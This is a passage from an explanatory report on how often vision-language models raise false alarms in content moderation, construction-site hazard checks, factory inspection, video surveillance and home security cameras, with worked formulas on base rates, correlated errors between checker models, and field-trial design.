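The rates so far come from collections that researchers filled with difficult images. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) instead used four groups of 1,000 real posts from Bluesky, a social network. Two of them labeled every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The models received the full policy. The rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

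| Group of posts | Harmless posts in it | Gemini 3.5 | Qwen3.5 | Gemma 4 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified organizations | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 973 | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Unlabeled, but similar to labeled posts | 654 | 12% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Labeled as harmful by Bluesky | 163 | 68% | 67% | 74% | 75% |

A single model's false-positive rate ranges from zero to about three-quarters, depending on how closely the harmless posts resemble harmful ones. The random posts are the best guide to ordinary traffic. Only 2.7% of them were harmful, so even GPT-5.6's false-positive rate of 3.6% meant about seven in ten of its flags were wrong.

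The zeros in the first row are encouraging but limited evidence. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*, or 0.3% here. The posts also came from news organizations, universities and government bodies, which rarely post anything that looks like a violation.

In the last row, the decisions of both Bluesky's system and the models differ from the researchers' labels, some of which may be wrong. The posts also combine text with images, and the policy covers rudeness and sexual content, which are matters of judgment. The table therefore provides little evidence about whether the models report objects that are absent.

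Detailed instructions helped. The models flagged roughly half as many posts when Majumdar and colleagues added Bluesky's detailed rules to a prompt that had only short descriptions of the labels. Bluesky's own system, which combines automated classifiers with human moderators, raised no false flags on the random posts but found only 12% of the harmful ones.

Moderation models can also flag ordinary documents. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, measured false positives for NVIDIA's four-billion-parameter model on three collections whose contents they treated as all harmless. It flagged 6.0% of scanned documents, 3.0% of illustrated exam questions and 0.1% of science diagrams. Llama Guard 4, a larger model from Meta, flagged 1.5%, 6.1% and 0.1%. Singh and colleagues suggest that documents resemble private records. A scanned form may well show a real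 name and address, in which case the model identified the content correctly but wrongly classified it as unsafe.

The headline results of these tests average over all harmless images, without separate figures for toy guns, medical photographs, family photographs or works of art. They therefore don't show how often a model mistakes, say, a bath-time picture for abuse. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) gives one example of a false alarm for guns, though its system is an object detector, not a vision-language model. The detector mistakes a student's book for a gun, but avoids the error when it also uses information about the student's posture.

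Purpose-built classifiers remain competitive in at least one category. On UnsafeBench's sexual images, Piao and colleagues list an F1 score of 78.5% for the filter built into the image generator Stable Diffusion. Two general vision-language models scored much lower, Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 35.5% and LLaVA-1.6 at 41.4%, while GLM-4V scored slightly higher at 81.9%. The researchers' own moderation model reached 89.0%. A general model given a policy is easier to adapt than a fixed filter, but it isn't necessarily more accurate on the content the filter was built to detect.

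### Workers and excavators

Inspection models look for faults among mostly sound items, while moderation models look for forbidden content among ordinary pictures. The most detailed recent evidence on false reports comes from building sites.

In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) asked two open models whether a worker was dangerously close to an excavator. Software erased the workers from real site photographs and pasted one back in, either beside the machine or well clear of it. Manual screening left 355 pairs of pictures, plus a version of each scene without any worker. The table shows how often the models answered "hazard".

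| Scene | Correct answer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker near the excavator | Hazard | 85% | 100% |
| Worker far from the excavator | Safe | 76% | 100% |
| No worker | Safe | 11% | 100% |

Only the last row involves an absent object. In the middle row, the worker and the machine are both present, but the model misjudges the danger. That error is far more common for Qwen2.5-VL, and a test that measured only object hallucination would miss it.

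Even the last row does not measure hallucination alone. Models were asked whether "the visible worker" was inside the danger zone, which presupposes a worker, and could answer only "hazard" or "safe". InternVL3.5 may therefore have answered "hazard" without detecting anyone. It also gave that answer for 92% of unedited photographs of excavators without workers, and even for 52% of photographs of workers without excavators. Qwen2.5-VL's rates on the same photographs were 34% and 2%. Each set had only 50 photographs.

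Qwen2.5-VL had answered "hazard" for 76% of the pictures with a distant worker, but when Zhou asked whether a worker was visible, it answered yes for only 55% of them. In at least a fifth of these pictures, therefore, the model flagged a hazard to a worker whom it did not confirm was visible.

Distance made little difference. Among the quarter of scenes with the most distant workers, Qwen2.5-VL still reported a hazard in 66%. To find out why, Zhou split the model's hazard score *S* into parts:

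$$S = b + \Delta r + \varepsilon$$

Here *r* is 0 for a distant worker and 1 for a near one, *b* is the average score with a distant worker, Δ is the average increase when the worker moves close, and *ε* is the remainder. The model answers "hazard" when *S* is above zero. For Qwen2.5-VL, *b* was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62, so the average scene scored as a hazard even when the worker was distant. Adding a distant worker to an empty scene raised the score by 1.48, 2.4 times as much as moving that worker into danger. For InternVL3.5, the ratio was 3.2.

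Zhou concludes that the models encode the distance internally but that it has little effect on their answers. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal signals separated near from far scenes better than the model's answers did. For Qwen2.5-VL, the classifier scored 0.82 and the answers scored 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. When Zhou used the classifier's output to correct Qwen2.5-VL's answers, the share of safe scenes the model cleared rose from 36% to 58%, with no loss in detected hazards.

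That correction isn't ready for use on building sites. On 140 unedited photographs, the classifier scored 0.52, which is no better than guessing. It may have learned something specific to the edited pictures, which show a single upright worker at different points along one strip of ground. The low score also weakens the claim that the models register distance in ordinary photographs.

The unedited photographs gave the worst practical result. Half showed a worker inside an excavator's operating radius, and half showed a worker and an excavator in a compliant scene. Qwen2.5-VL flagged 65 of the 70 violations but also 62 of the 70 compliant scenes. The source collection has 654 compliant scenes with both a worker and an excavator, and 70 violations. At those rates, about 10% of the alerts would be correct, which is hardly better than flagging every such photograph.

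Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters don't represent all current models, and other safety rules may be easier to check. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested yes/no checks of a different rule on the same photo collection. With one prompt, Qwen2-VL-2B, a much smaller model, had a precision of 66.0% and a recall of 67.3%, which aren't enough on their own to calculate a false-positive rate.

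For the excavator problem, purpose-built systems instead detect the worker and the machine, estimate the distance between them and apply a fixed limit. Zhou didn't compare one with the vision-language models, so the study doesn't show which would raise fewer false alarms. A fixed limit at least makes the alert depend on distance, but engineers have to set it for each camera's position and angle.

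*SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), another construction benchmark, includes hazard-free scenes and asks models to confirm that nothing is wrong. It groups these scenes with hazards that people and software often confuse with them. Tests of buildings and infrastructure need such scenes too. A model can also miss a hazard by reporting a fire extinguisher or handrail that isn't there. The closest evidence on this error is still the test with removed object parts, which recent models often reported as visible.

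### Factory parts and baggage

Nearly every part on a production line is sound, so a useful test needs thousands of sound parts. By the same 3/*n* rule, 300 sound parts without a false rejection only show that the false rejection rate is below about 1%. Testers also need to publish the share of sound parts rejected separately from the share of defects missed.

MMAD (2025) is the best-known benchmark for vision-language models in factories. *RobustMAD* (2026) describes it as the first systematic comparison of such models on industrial defects, but criticizes its multiple-choice format because an inspector would ask open questions. The format can also hide hallucination, since a model that would invent a defect when describing a part unaided might choose the right answer from a list.

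*Can Multimodal Large Language Models be Guided to Improve Industrial Anomaly Detection?* (2025) tested showing the model a reference image, a remedy most factories could apply. Before the model judged a part, software retrieved the most similar picture of a defect-free part for comparison. Accuracy in detecting defects rose by about six percentage points compared with no reference. *M3-AD* (2026) instead trains the model to recognize unreliable first answers and revise them.

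A reader cannot calculate the false rejection rate from the six-point gain in accuracy, because the model may have reported fewer nonexistent scratches or detected more real ones. Purpose-built systems in factories usually mark defects pixel by pixel, so an inspector can immediately see what the software has flagged. A sentence such as "there is a crack near the rim" takes longer to check, especially when the reported defect does not exist.

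Baggage X-rays differ from the photographs that vision-language models mostly learn from because the rays pass through everything in the bag. A laptop, a charger and a water bottle can overlap in one image, and their combined outline can suggest an object that isn't there. Vision-language models built for baggage X-rays include those in *STING-BEE* (2025) and *OneFocus* (2026). *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) adds an image from a second angle, where objects that overlapped in the first may appear apart.

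There is too little evidence on baggage to say how often these models report a prohibited item in a harmless bag. Scores on X-ray collections don't establish this rate if most of the images contain a prohibited item. Rates from photographs are not a safe substitute, because a model that rarely reports a nonexistent knife on a kitchen table might often report one in a gray-and-orange X-ray of tangled cables.

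### What a false report costs

The harm from a false report depends on what happens next. A user whose post is wrongly removed loses an audience, and possibly an account, until someone grants an appeal. A false report on a bag delays the passenger by some minutes, intrudes on their privacy, and takes an officer away from the queue. A falsely reported defect costs the price of the part if a machine scraps it automatically, but requires only a second look if a person checks it first. On a building site, a falsely reported hazard can stop an excavator and leave a crew idle.

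Missed detections cost something too. Suppose that acting on a false report costs *C<sub>F</sub>* and ignoring a true one costs *C<sub>M</sub>*. If *q* is the probability that a report is correct, acting on it is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

In an invented example, a sound part is worth $20 and a defective part that reaches a customer costs $980. Scrapping every reported part then pays off if more than 2% of the reports are correct. If a worker can check each reported part first for $1, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The check lowers *C<sub>F</sub>*, so even a poor model can be worth using, provided that the worker reliably recognizes a sound part.

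The choice of model also depends on how much harm missed material and false reports would each cause. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models that screen content for advertisers and found that Google's Gemini models caught more of the relevant material, while GPT-4o and its smaller version raised fewer false reports. A platform that removes posts automatically has more reason to choose a model that raises fewer false reports than one that sends every flag to a moderator.

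Missed hazards and false alarms are hardest to weigh against each other on a building site, where a missed hazard can kill. Zhou cites official figures of 1,034 deaths in the US construction industry in 2024. That toll might justify stopping work for alerts that are correct only 10% of the time if they helped to pick out dangerous scenes, but Qwen2.5-VL's alerts barely did, because it flagged compliant scenes almost as often as violations. A crew that stopped for every alert would lose nearly as much time as one that stopped whenever a worker and an excavator were in the same picture, and would probably soon start ignoring the alerts.

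## From a test score to false alarms at a real site

To predict how many alarms to expect and how many of them will be real, an operator needs to know how often the object appears and how often the software looks for it, as well as the false-positive rate.

### Precision when the object is rare

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Correct reports then make up a share *br* of all images, and false ones a share (1 − *b*)*f*, which gives

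$$\text{precision} = \frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}$$

A system that detects weapons in short video clips with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 would score excellently on most of the tests described so far. At a site where a weapon is visible in one clip per million, it would make an average of 0.95 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones in a million clips, so about one alarm in 1,050 would be real.

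A site with 100 cameras recording ten-second clips would produce a million clips in about 28 hours. The guards would get about 860 false alarms a day, and a weapon would appear nearly every day, far more often than at most sites. If a weapon appeared once a year, about one alarm in 330,000 would be real.

Better recall would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if the system caught every weapon, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real, whereas cutting the false-positive rate *f* to a tenth of its current value would make one in 106 real. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to be about equal to *br*, or roughly one false report per million clips.

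The formula also explains why a model with high precision in a test can have much lower precision at a real site. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorVLM-v2*, tested a vision-language model for an underground mine on 862 events, of which 732 were violations of safety rules and 130 were harmless. The model's reports of violations were right 88% of the time, but it flagged 75 of the 130 harmless events, a false-positive rate of 58%. If only 1% of events in the mine were violations, and the harmless ones resembled those in the test, about 1.3% of the reports would be right.

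Alerts at Navy Pier, a tourist attraction in Chicago, suggest how rare real threats are. CBS News reported that gun-detection software from ZeroEyes produced 45 alerts there during part of 2024, none of which led to a security issue. Some of the alerts may still have been correct, since the software would be right to flag an off-duty officer's pistol. The head of security valued the system because a team could look into each alert, which would not be manageable with 860 alerts a day.

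### From frames to alarms per day

The daily number of false flags is roughly the number of cameras, times the frames each sends per day, times the questions asked about each frame, times the false-positive rate per question. On normal videos, Qwen2.5-VL wrongly flagged 0.07% of frames per question in the VESSI tests by Cavasin and colleagues. A camera that sends one frame a second sends 3,600 an hour, so the model would wrongly flag about 2.5 an hour for each question. With one question, that is about 60 a day for one camera and 6,000 for 100 cameras. Asking all 13 of the VESSI crime questions could raise the daily total for 100 cameras to nearly 79,000.

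These are counts of flagged frames. A guard would see fewer incidents, because two frames taken a second apart are almost identical, and a shadow that causes a false detection in one will probably cause another in the next.

The VESSI results show this clustering. False flags appeared in 1.5% of the video-question pairs. If they had fallen independently, about 9% of pairs would have contained at least one, assuming the normal videos were about as long as the crime videos (two minutes on average). On the same assumption, the model flagged about six frames in each affected pair. Software that merged each run of flags into one event would therefore raise about 1,000 alarms a day over the 100 cameras.

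Merging repeated alerts makes the count more realistic but doesn't correct any errors. In a French trial of camera software in 2024, RATP, which runs the Paris metro, had its system wait at least 30 seconds before repeating an alert for the same camera, zone and type of event. A longer wait risks missing a new event, according to the evaluation of the trial on the government website Vie publique.

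Software can also wait to raise an alarm until several frames in a row are flagged. Requiring three would cut the 6,000 false flags a day to about one false alarm a year if errors were independent, but errors cluster, so the actual number would be much higher.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* reports a more believable gain for an object detector for fire and smoke. Alone, the detector raised a false alarm in 13 of 25 harmless clips. With filters and confirmation over several frames, it raised a false alarm in only one, and still found the fire or smoke in 23 of 24 clips. Some of the improvement probably came from the filters, which reject detections that have a low score or an implausible color or size. On single images, these filters alone cut false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9%, but they also cut detections from 89.7% to 53.6%. The sample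 is also small, so one false alarm in 25 clips is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

Waiting for a detection to persist before raising an alarm helps with brief errors, such as those caused by a passing cloud of steam, but not when the model mistakes a parked trailer for a person all night. It can also miss brief events, because a gun visible for two seconds appears in only about two frames at one frame per second.

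A single camera with a bad view can produce most of a site's false alarms. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a detector that helps drones follow people, and tests it on 4,200 frames with nobody in them. The detector made 0.65 false detections per frame in a video with dense, swaying vegetation, compared with 0.17 to 0.19 in two calmer videos. An operator who looks only at the average over all cameras won't notice that one of them needs to be pointed away from vegetation.

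### When a second model checks the first

Many systems pass each alert to a second model before a guard sees it. If the two models' errors are independent, their false-positive rates multiply, and so do their recalls. If the second model confirms 5% of the first model's false alarms and 95% of its real alarms, the false-positive rate in the weapon example falls from 0.001 to 0.00005 and recall falls from 0.95 to 0.90. About one alarm in 56 is then real, compared with one in 1,050 before.

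But if a reflection in a shop window fooled the first model, the second model gets the same reflection. Let *s* be the share of the first model's false alarms whose cause always fools the second model as well, and let *f*<sub>2</sub> be the share of the others that it confirms. The share of false alarms that survive the check is

$$c = s + (1-s)f_2$$

| False alarms whose cause always fools both models (*s*) | False alarms removed | Alarms that are real |
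|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 1 in 56 |
| 20% | 76% | 1 in 267 |
| 50% | 48% | 1 in 583 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 in 1,109 |

In the last row, the check makes things slightly worse than having no second model, because it still rejects some real weapons.

Augustin and colleagues came closest to measuring *c* directly in real models. They found that other models repeated between 11% and 60% of one model's false reports, so a second model would have removed between 40% and 89% of those errors.

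Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 vision-language models on three collections of questions about pictures. On the main collection, the correlation between two models' scores on the same questions averaged 0.67 for models from the same family, such as two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.53 for models from different families. For two models that are each wrong a share *e* of the time, with correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

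$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

When one model checks another and each is wrong on 10% of yes/no questions, the checker would catch 90% of the first model's errors if the two models' errors were independent. It would catch 42% if the errors had a correlation of 0.53, and 30% at 0.67. Adding more checkers also has limited value, because Bugaud estimates that all 17 models together were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

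The questions in that study cover counting and reading text as well as objects, and some of the shared "errors" are probably mistakes in the answer key, so the overlap in false reports of objects could be quite different. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found low correlations between models with different architectures, using questions on college subjects. Answers to such questions depend partly on what each model has learned about electronics or psychology, which matters little for telling whether someone is on a loading dock. Both studies found more overlap between closely related models, which is a good reason to take the checker from another family. This advantage may shrink over time, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models make more similar errors.

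Requiring high confidence from the second model may not help either. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much six models' answer probabilities changed. On many pictures they barely changed, and these tended to be the same pictures for different models (an average rank correlation of 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). Zhang shows six examples in which three models all gave the same kind of wrong answer with over 99% confidence. Some of these are overlooked objects or misread colors, so they illustrate shared failures to see what is in the picture more than shared false alarms.

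Blurring could also be used to check a model's reports. If a model still reports a knife after software has blurred the place where the knife is supposed to be, the report probably isn't based on the picture. On POPE, Qwen3-VL answered 10.5% of questions wrong in the fifth where blurring changed its answers least, and none wrong in the fifth where blurring changed them most. On another benchmark the pattern was reversed, with 15% wrong where blurring changed answers least and 25% where it changed them most, so an operator would have to find out which pattern applies to the site's own footage.

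Zhou's pictures of excavators and distant workers are an extreme case of overlap between two models' false alarms. InternVL3.5 labelled every one of these safe scenes a hazard, so using it to check Qwen2.5-VL's alarms would have removed none of the false ones. Using Qwen2.5-VL to check InternVL3.5's alarms would have removed about a quarter of the false ones.

Some designs start with a lightweight filter to save computing power. In *Cerberus* (2025), a surveillance system, the filter keeps over 95% of suspicious frames but also lets through many normal ones. A vision-language model then describes the remaining frames, and a separate text model compares the descriptions with a set of rules. These later stages can't recover frames the filter discards. Discarding empty frames also raises the base rate in the remaining footage, but precision improves only if some of the discarded frames would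 have caused false alarms.

A checker's test score can be misleading too. The second stage in *Moving Like a Human*, which isn't a vision-language model, scored 0.94 in its own test at separating people from other things, where guessing gives 0.5. Placed behind the detector, it cut false detections only from 0.338 to 0.165 per frame, perhaps because the detector had already removed the easy cases. A stricter threshold on the detector, without any second stage, cut them to 0.012, but presumably missed more people.

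### How much harmless footage a test needs

The 3/*n* limit used earlier for moderation and factory tests comes from a short calculation. If a system's true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance that it raises no false alarm in *n* independent clips is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 3,000 clips produces no false alarms, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one false alarm more than 95% of the time. Lowering that limit to one in a million, the rate at which half the alarms in the weapon example would be real, takes three million clips with no false alarms. For a test of *n* clips, the limit rises from about 3/*n* with no false alarms to 4.7/*n* with one and 6.3/*n* with two.

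The rule requires independent clips, and frames from one video are anything but. If *m* frames from the same video have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. At a correlation of 0.5, a two-minute video sampled once a second is worth about two. The 50 normal videos behind the 0.07% figure are thus a much smaller sample than their thousands of frames suggest, and the estimate of 6,000 flags a day could be far off for a particular site.

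Counting in camera-days avoids some of this trouble. If ten cameras run for 30 days without a false alarm, that makes 300 camera-days, and the limit is 0.01 false alarms per camera per day, or one a day for 100 similar cameras. But camera-days aren't fully independent, because ten cameras on the same car park share the same weather. If the month is dry, the count provides no evidence about false alarms caused by puddles.

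Testers also need a sample to estimate recall. If they stage 60 weapons and the system reports all of them, it may still miss up to 5% of weapons.

### Alarm counts from real sites

The French trial produced the most useful independent figures. A law passed for the 2024 Olympics let police and transport operators test software designed to detect events such as intrusions, abandoned objects and dense crowds. An independent committee evaluated it. The software used older detection methods, so its alarm rates don't apply to vision-language models. The table shows alarms from the Cannes Film Festival and from the metro during the Olympics, with per-camera rates calculated from the committee's counts.

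| | Cannes Film Festival | Paris metro (RATP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in use at a time | 17 | 300 |
| Days | 13 | 20 |
| Alarms | 37,194 | 2,085 |
| Alarms per camera per day | 168 | 0.35 |
| False alarms per camera per day | Not published | 0.09 |
| Outcome | No alarm needed an officer on site | 14 alarms relevant to operations |

At Cannes, one municipal police officer at a time handled the alarms, which arrived every 30 seconds on average, day and night. The officers processed 25,639 of them. Some of the alarms were correct, because the software could detect people crossing a line or moving in the wrong direction. But it also raised gun alarms for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and it missed some pistols that police officers wore close to the body.

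The metro's false-alarm figures are much better. About 75% of its alarms were correct, and each camera raised a false one about every 12 days. But only 14 of the 2,085 alarms, or 0.7%, were relevant to operations. The committee distinguishes technical false positives, where the software is wrong, from operational ones, where it correctly reports something nobody needs to know, such as a maintenance worker on the tracks. Precision, as usually calculated, counts only technical false positives. The stations also already had many security staff, so the software could add little.

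Detecting abandoned objects caused the most trouble. At SNCF, the national railway, 168 of the 270 abandoned-object alerts during the Olympics were false. Station furniture caused 94 of these, and reflections, puddles and changes in light caused another 35. Of the 102 correct alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment, and SNCF considered only the other 21 relevant. The software also sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

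A low alarm count can also mean that the system is not very sensitive. RATP set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" alert so high that it received none during the Olympics. Nobody knows how many real events the software missed, because the operators rarely had people watch the same footage and the staged events the committee wanted never took place. The French Senate concluded in February 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either keeping the system or dropping it.

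No comparable independent trial of a vision-language model seems to have been published. The closest is the mine deployment by Wu and colleagues, who built the system themselves. The system monitored ten cameras for four months, and reviewers confirmed 89 of the violations it reported. Inspectors who watched the same cameras for 18 hours a day found 32.

The paper also mentions seven "incorrect identifications" during those months. If these were all the false alarms, the rate would be about 0.006 per camera per day. That seems inconsistent with the earlier test, in which the model flagged 58% of harmless events. At that rate, seven false alarms would mean that the ten cameras recorded only about 12 harmless events involving people in four months. Wu and colleagues retrained the model before the deployment, but its accuracy rose only from 69.8% to 77.2%. The seven are more likely to be cases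 that the reviewers chose to record, in which the system named the wrong rule or misread a situation. The number of alerts that reviewers rejected, which is the figure a buyer most needs, is unknown.

### Running a field trial

In the trade-press article *AI in Security*, Carnevale (2026) advises buyers to test such systems in real conditions and to set measures for both false positives and missed events. Setting the measures before the test matters, because an operator who has already seen the alarms will find it hard to define a false one impartially.

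**The system should be limited to a fixed list of reports.** The mine system could answer only with one of 35 rule codes or "no violation", so it could not report an unrelated object such as a zebra. SNCF limited its trial to four types of event that its staff needed to know about. Each permitted report also needs a written definition that settles, for example, whether a suitcase is abandoned if its owner is standing just outside the picture. The French operators settled such questions differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare.

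**Local footage without the object** should be collected from every camera that will be in use, by day and night and in bad weather. It should also include lookalikes. The French trial provides a good list for a public place: benches, bins, cleaning machines, puddles, strollers and bag straps.

Testers should report the rate for lookalikes separately and then weight it by how common they are. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of clips with a lookalike and 0.01% of all other harmless clips. If one harmless clip in 100 contains a lookalike, the overall rate is

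$$0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0021$$

and about 95% of the false alarms come from lookalikes. A test set without them would have made the system look 20 times better than it is.

Real weapons and fires are too rare to wait for, so testers have to carry replicas past the cameras or leave bags on platforms, after warning the police and staff. They should vary the distance and light, and partly hide some of the objects. At one Olympic site, the software detected two police patrols in a closed area, and the French committee asked whether it had missed any others. It hadn't, but two events are far too few to estimate recall.

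The people who label what each clip shows shouldn't know what the model reported. In daily use, SNCF similarly preferred not to mark the cause of an alert on the screen, so that staff would analyze the image without being influenced, though RATP would have liked the marking.

**The system should run silently**, processing live footage and logging its alerts without sending them to guards. Someone reviews every logged alert, plus a random sample of footage without alerts to look for missed events. SNCF's experience shows why this phase is worth the time. In the 23 days of preparation before the Olympics, 437 of its 662 alerts were false, but during the Games less than 20% were. A fixed number of days isn't enough by itself. The French operators adjusted their settings in fine weather and had to switch off some cameras temporarily when heavy rain fell at the start of the Games.

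**Choose the threshold by cost.** If a false alarm costs *C<sub>F</sub>* and a missed object costs *C<sub>M</sub>*, the expected cost over *N* clips is

$$N\,\bigl[(1-b)\,f\,C_F + b\,(1-r)\,C_M\bigr]$$

and the best threshold is the one that makes this smallest. In the weapon example, suppose a stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 and recall from 0.95 to 0.70. Over a million clips, the looser threshold produces 900 more false alarms and catches 0.25 more weapons. If a guard can clear a false alarm for $20, the looser threshold pays off when a missed weapon costs more than $72,000, which it surely does. If every false alarm sends armed police at a cost of $1,000, the figure is $3.6 million, and money is a poor measure of what happens to the person they stop. The calculation also assumes that guards judge every alarm correctly, which reviewers don't always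 do.

A model that answers only "yes" or "no" has no confidence threshold to adjust, but the operator can vary how many flagged frames it takes to raise an alarm. Cavasin and colleagues kept the reviewer's workload constant instead. For each model, they set the confidence cutoff at the tenth-highest value among its positive answers, which leaves a shortlist of about ten frames. On a day with 15 real incidents, some will be left off the shortlist.

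Whatever the method, the operator has to measure the final error rates on footage that wasn't used to choose the setting, because the setting will partly fit chance features of the clips it was chosen on.

**A system needs retesting after every change.** The simplest way to test a new model version is to run it and the old one on the same recorded footage and look at the clips where their results differ. This applies to retraining too. Wu and colleagues returned 500 corrected clips to the training set in each of four rounds, and a site that does this needs to keep other clips back for testing. A system also needs retesting after a camera moves. In the French trial, a knock or maintenance work could shift the picture away from the zone the software was supposed to watch, which caused many false alarms and missed events until staff redid the setup.

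## Error reports from home cameras and online platforms

Home camera owners can often spot a false description because they usually know who was at home and what their pets look like. Their complaints, along with a few trials by journalists, are the clearest public record of errors in generated descriptions in daily use. Large online platforms publish error figures for millions of automated decisions, but not the pictures that would explain the errors.

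### From a clip to an alert

Older home cameras send alerts such as "person detected". Google's Nest, Wyze, and Amazon's Ring and Blink cameras now send a sentence describing what they filmed, usually as part of a paid plan. Prospero (2026), in *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google*, reports that Apple has added descriptive alerts too.

Whitwam (2025), in *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, a review for the technology site Ars Technica, explains how Google's version works. The camera saves a clip when it detects an event. Google's Gemini model receives only these clips and describes each one in text. In the evening, the software condenses the day's descriptions into a summary called a Home Brief.

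Footage of an empty room reaches the model only when something has triggered the camera, such as the headlights of a passing car. These clips are probably harder for the model than a random sample of footage from an empty house.

### Fires, bears and people in empty rooms

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal collected cases from camera owners, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Kristi Buckley, a federal contractor in Houston, was at work when her Wyze camera alerted her that the neighbor's house was on fire. The video showed a car's red brake lights in the dark. She has continued to receive false fire alerts, and a funnel-shaped reflection in her window produced the alert "Tornado sighted."

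On Long Island, Tauf Chowdhury's Ring camera reported "a dark-colored bear", which turned out to be a fat raccoon. Chowdhury doubted it was a bear but worried it might be a person. Vanessa Soderstrom was at home in Florida with her teenage niece when her Blink camera reported someone at the sliding glass door. The camera had filmed the niece's reflection. A later alert reported a brown bear in the yard, but it was Soderstrom sweeping in brown clothes.

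These are all misidentifications, because something visible prompted each report. The repeated false reports of fire in Buckley's case also fit the finding by Augustin and colleagues that errors cluster around similar pictures.

Reports of people in empty rooms are closer to invention. Whitwam, who had one indoor camera and a couple outdoors, several times got a report of a person when the clip showed a dog or an empty room. Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need* (2025) describes a Home Brief in which someone walked into a living room, sat on a recliner and returned in the evening. The owner posted it on Reddit and wrote that nobody had been home for the whole 24 hours. Some of these apparent inventions may be misread light or shadows. Another user's indoor cameras reported a person moving in the room when a car drove past at night with its lights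 on, and Whitwam suspected that a shadow caused at least some of the empty-room reports.

Burglars are rare, so nearly every alert about a person in an empty house is false. If a camera records 20 clips a day while the family is out, and the model wrongly reports a person in 0.1% of them, the family gets about seven false alerts a year. With one burglary every 50 years, that is about 365 false alerts for each real one. Whitwam expected to ignore even a correct alert about a stranger in the house after only a few false alerts.

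Pets are a common source of error. Gemini repeatedly described Whitwam's dogs as deer. *Gemini in Google Home Keeps Mistaking My Dog for a Cat*, a magazine trial, also found that Gemini misidentified an action, reporting "Person walks up stairs" when people had only passed on the sidewalk.

Whitwam points out that someone who had already watched clips of the dogs wouldn't think they were deer. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told the Journal that such systems "really don't have any common sense". Owners can supply some of the missing context. After Whitwam corrected the system, it reported deer less often and sometimes added that the deer was "probably" a dog. But such corrections may also make the system more likely to describe a real coyote as a dog. None of Whitwam's corrections or instructions stopped it from reporting people in empty rooms.

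### Summaries written from text

In *I let Gemini watch my family for the weekend*, a trial for The Verge, Tuohy filled a house with Nest cameras for 72 hours over Halloween. The individual alerts were mostly accurate, but Tuohy noticed two major errors. The system called a dog a fox, and while a package sat on the doorstep, it described everyone who approached as delivering it.

The evening summaries were worse, at "about 80 percent correct". The Halloween summary described Tuohy's daughter greeting trick-or-treaters alongside her mother, but the daughter was out. Another described Tuohy and her husband relaxing on the couch with other people, when the two were alone.

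Tuohy found that the summaries turned accurate descriptions into false stories. If Google's software writes the summaries from those descriptions, as Whitwam reports, then the mention of the absent daughter probably originated in a step that works from text, not video. Better vision would not prevent that kind of error, but a simple check that rejects any sentence naming a person whom none of the descriptions mention might. The same risk exists wherever a system condenses clip descriptions into a report, including a guard's report on a night shift.

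### Weapons the alerts left out

Tuohy also brandished a large knife at the camera. The descriptions used words such as "chopping" and "carving" but never mentioned a knife. When her husband left the house with a shotgun, the alert said he was carrying a garden tool.

The shotgun alert contains two errors, a missed weapon and a hallucinated tool. The ORIC results would predict this combination, because models in that test overlooked out-of-place objects and reported absent ones that suited the scene. But Google may also have set the system to avoid naming weapons. Tuohy asked the company about this and had received no answer when the review was published. The word "carving" suggests that the model had detected the knife, which fits a deliberate restriction better than poor vision.

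A test with replica weapons would show how often the alerts fail to mention such weapons, whatever the reason. Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, reports that Google's descriptions can now mention noises such as breaking glass, and Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* includes gunshots among these noises. The camera only captures the sound if a visual trigger, such as motion or a person, has already started a recording.

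An alert can also be accurate but leave out what matters. In the Journal's article, a Blink customer in Maine stared into the camera wearing a mask of Pennywise, the murderous clown from a horror film. The alert reported a person standing on the porch and looking around, but didn't mention the mask. This description would get a perfect score on a test that counted only hallucinations.

### The companies' replies

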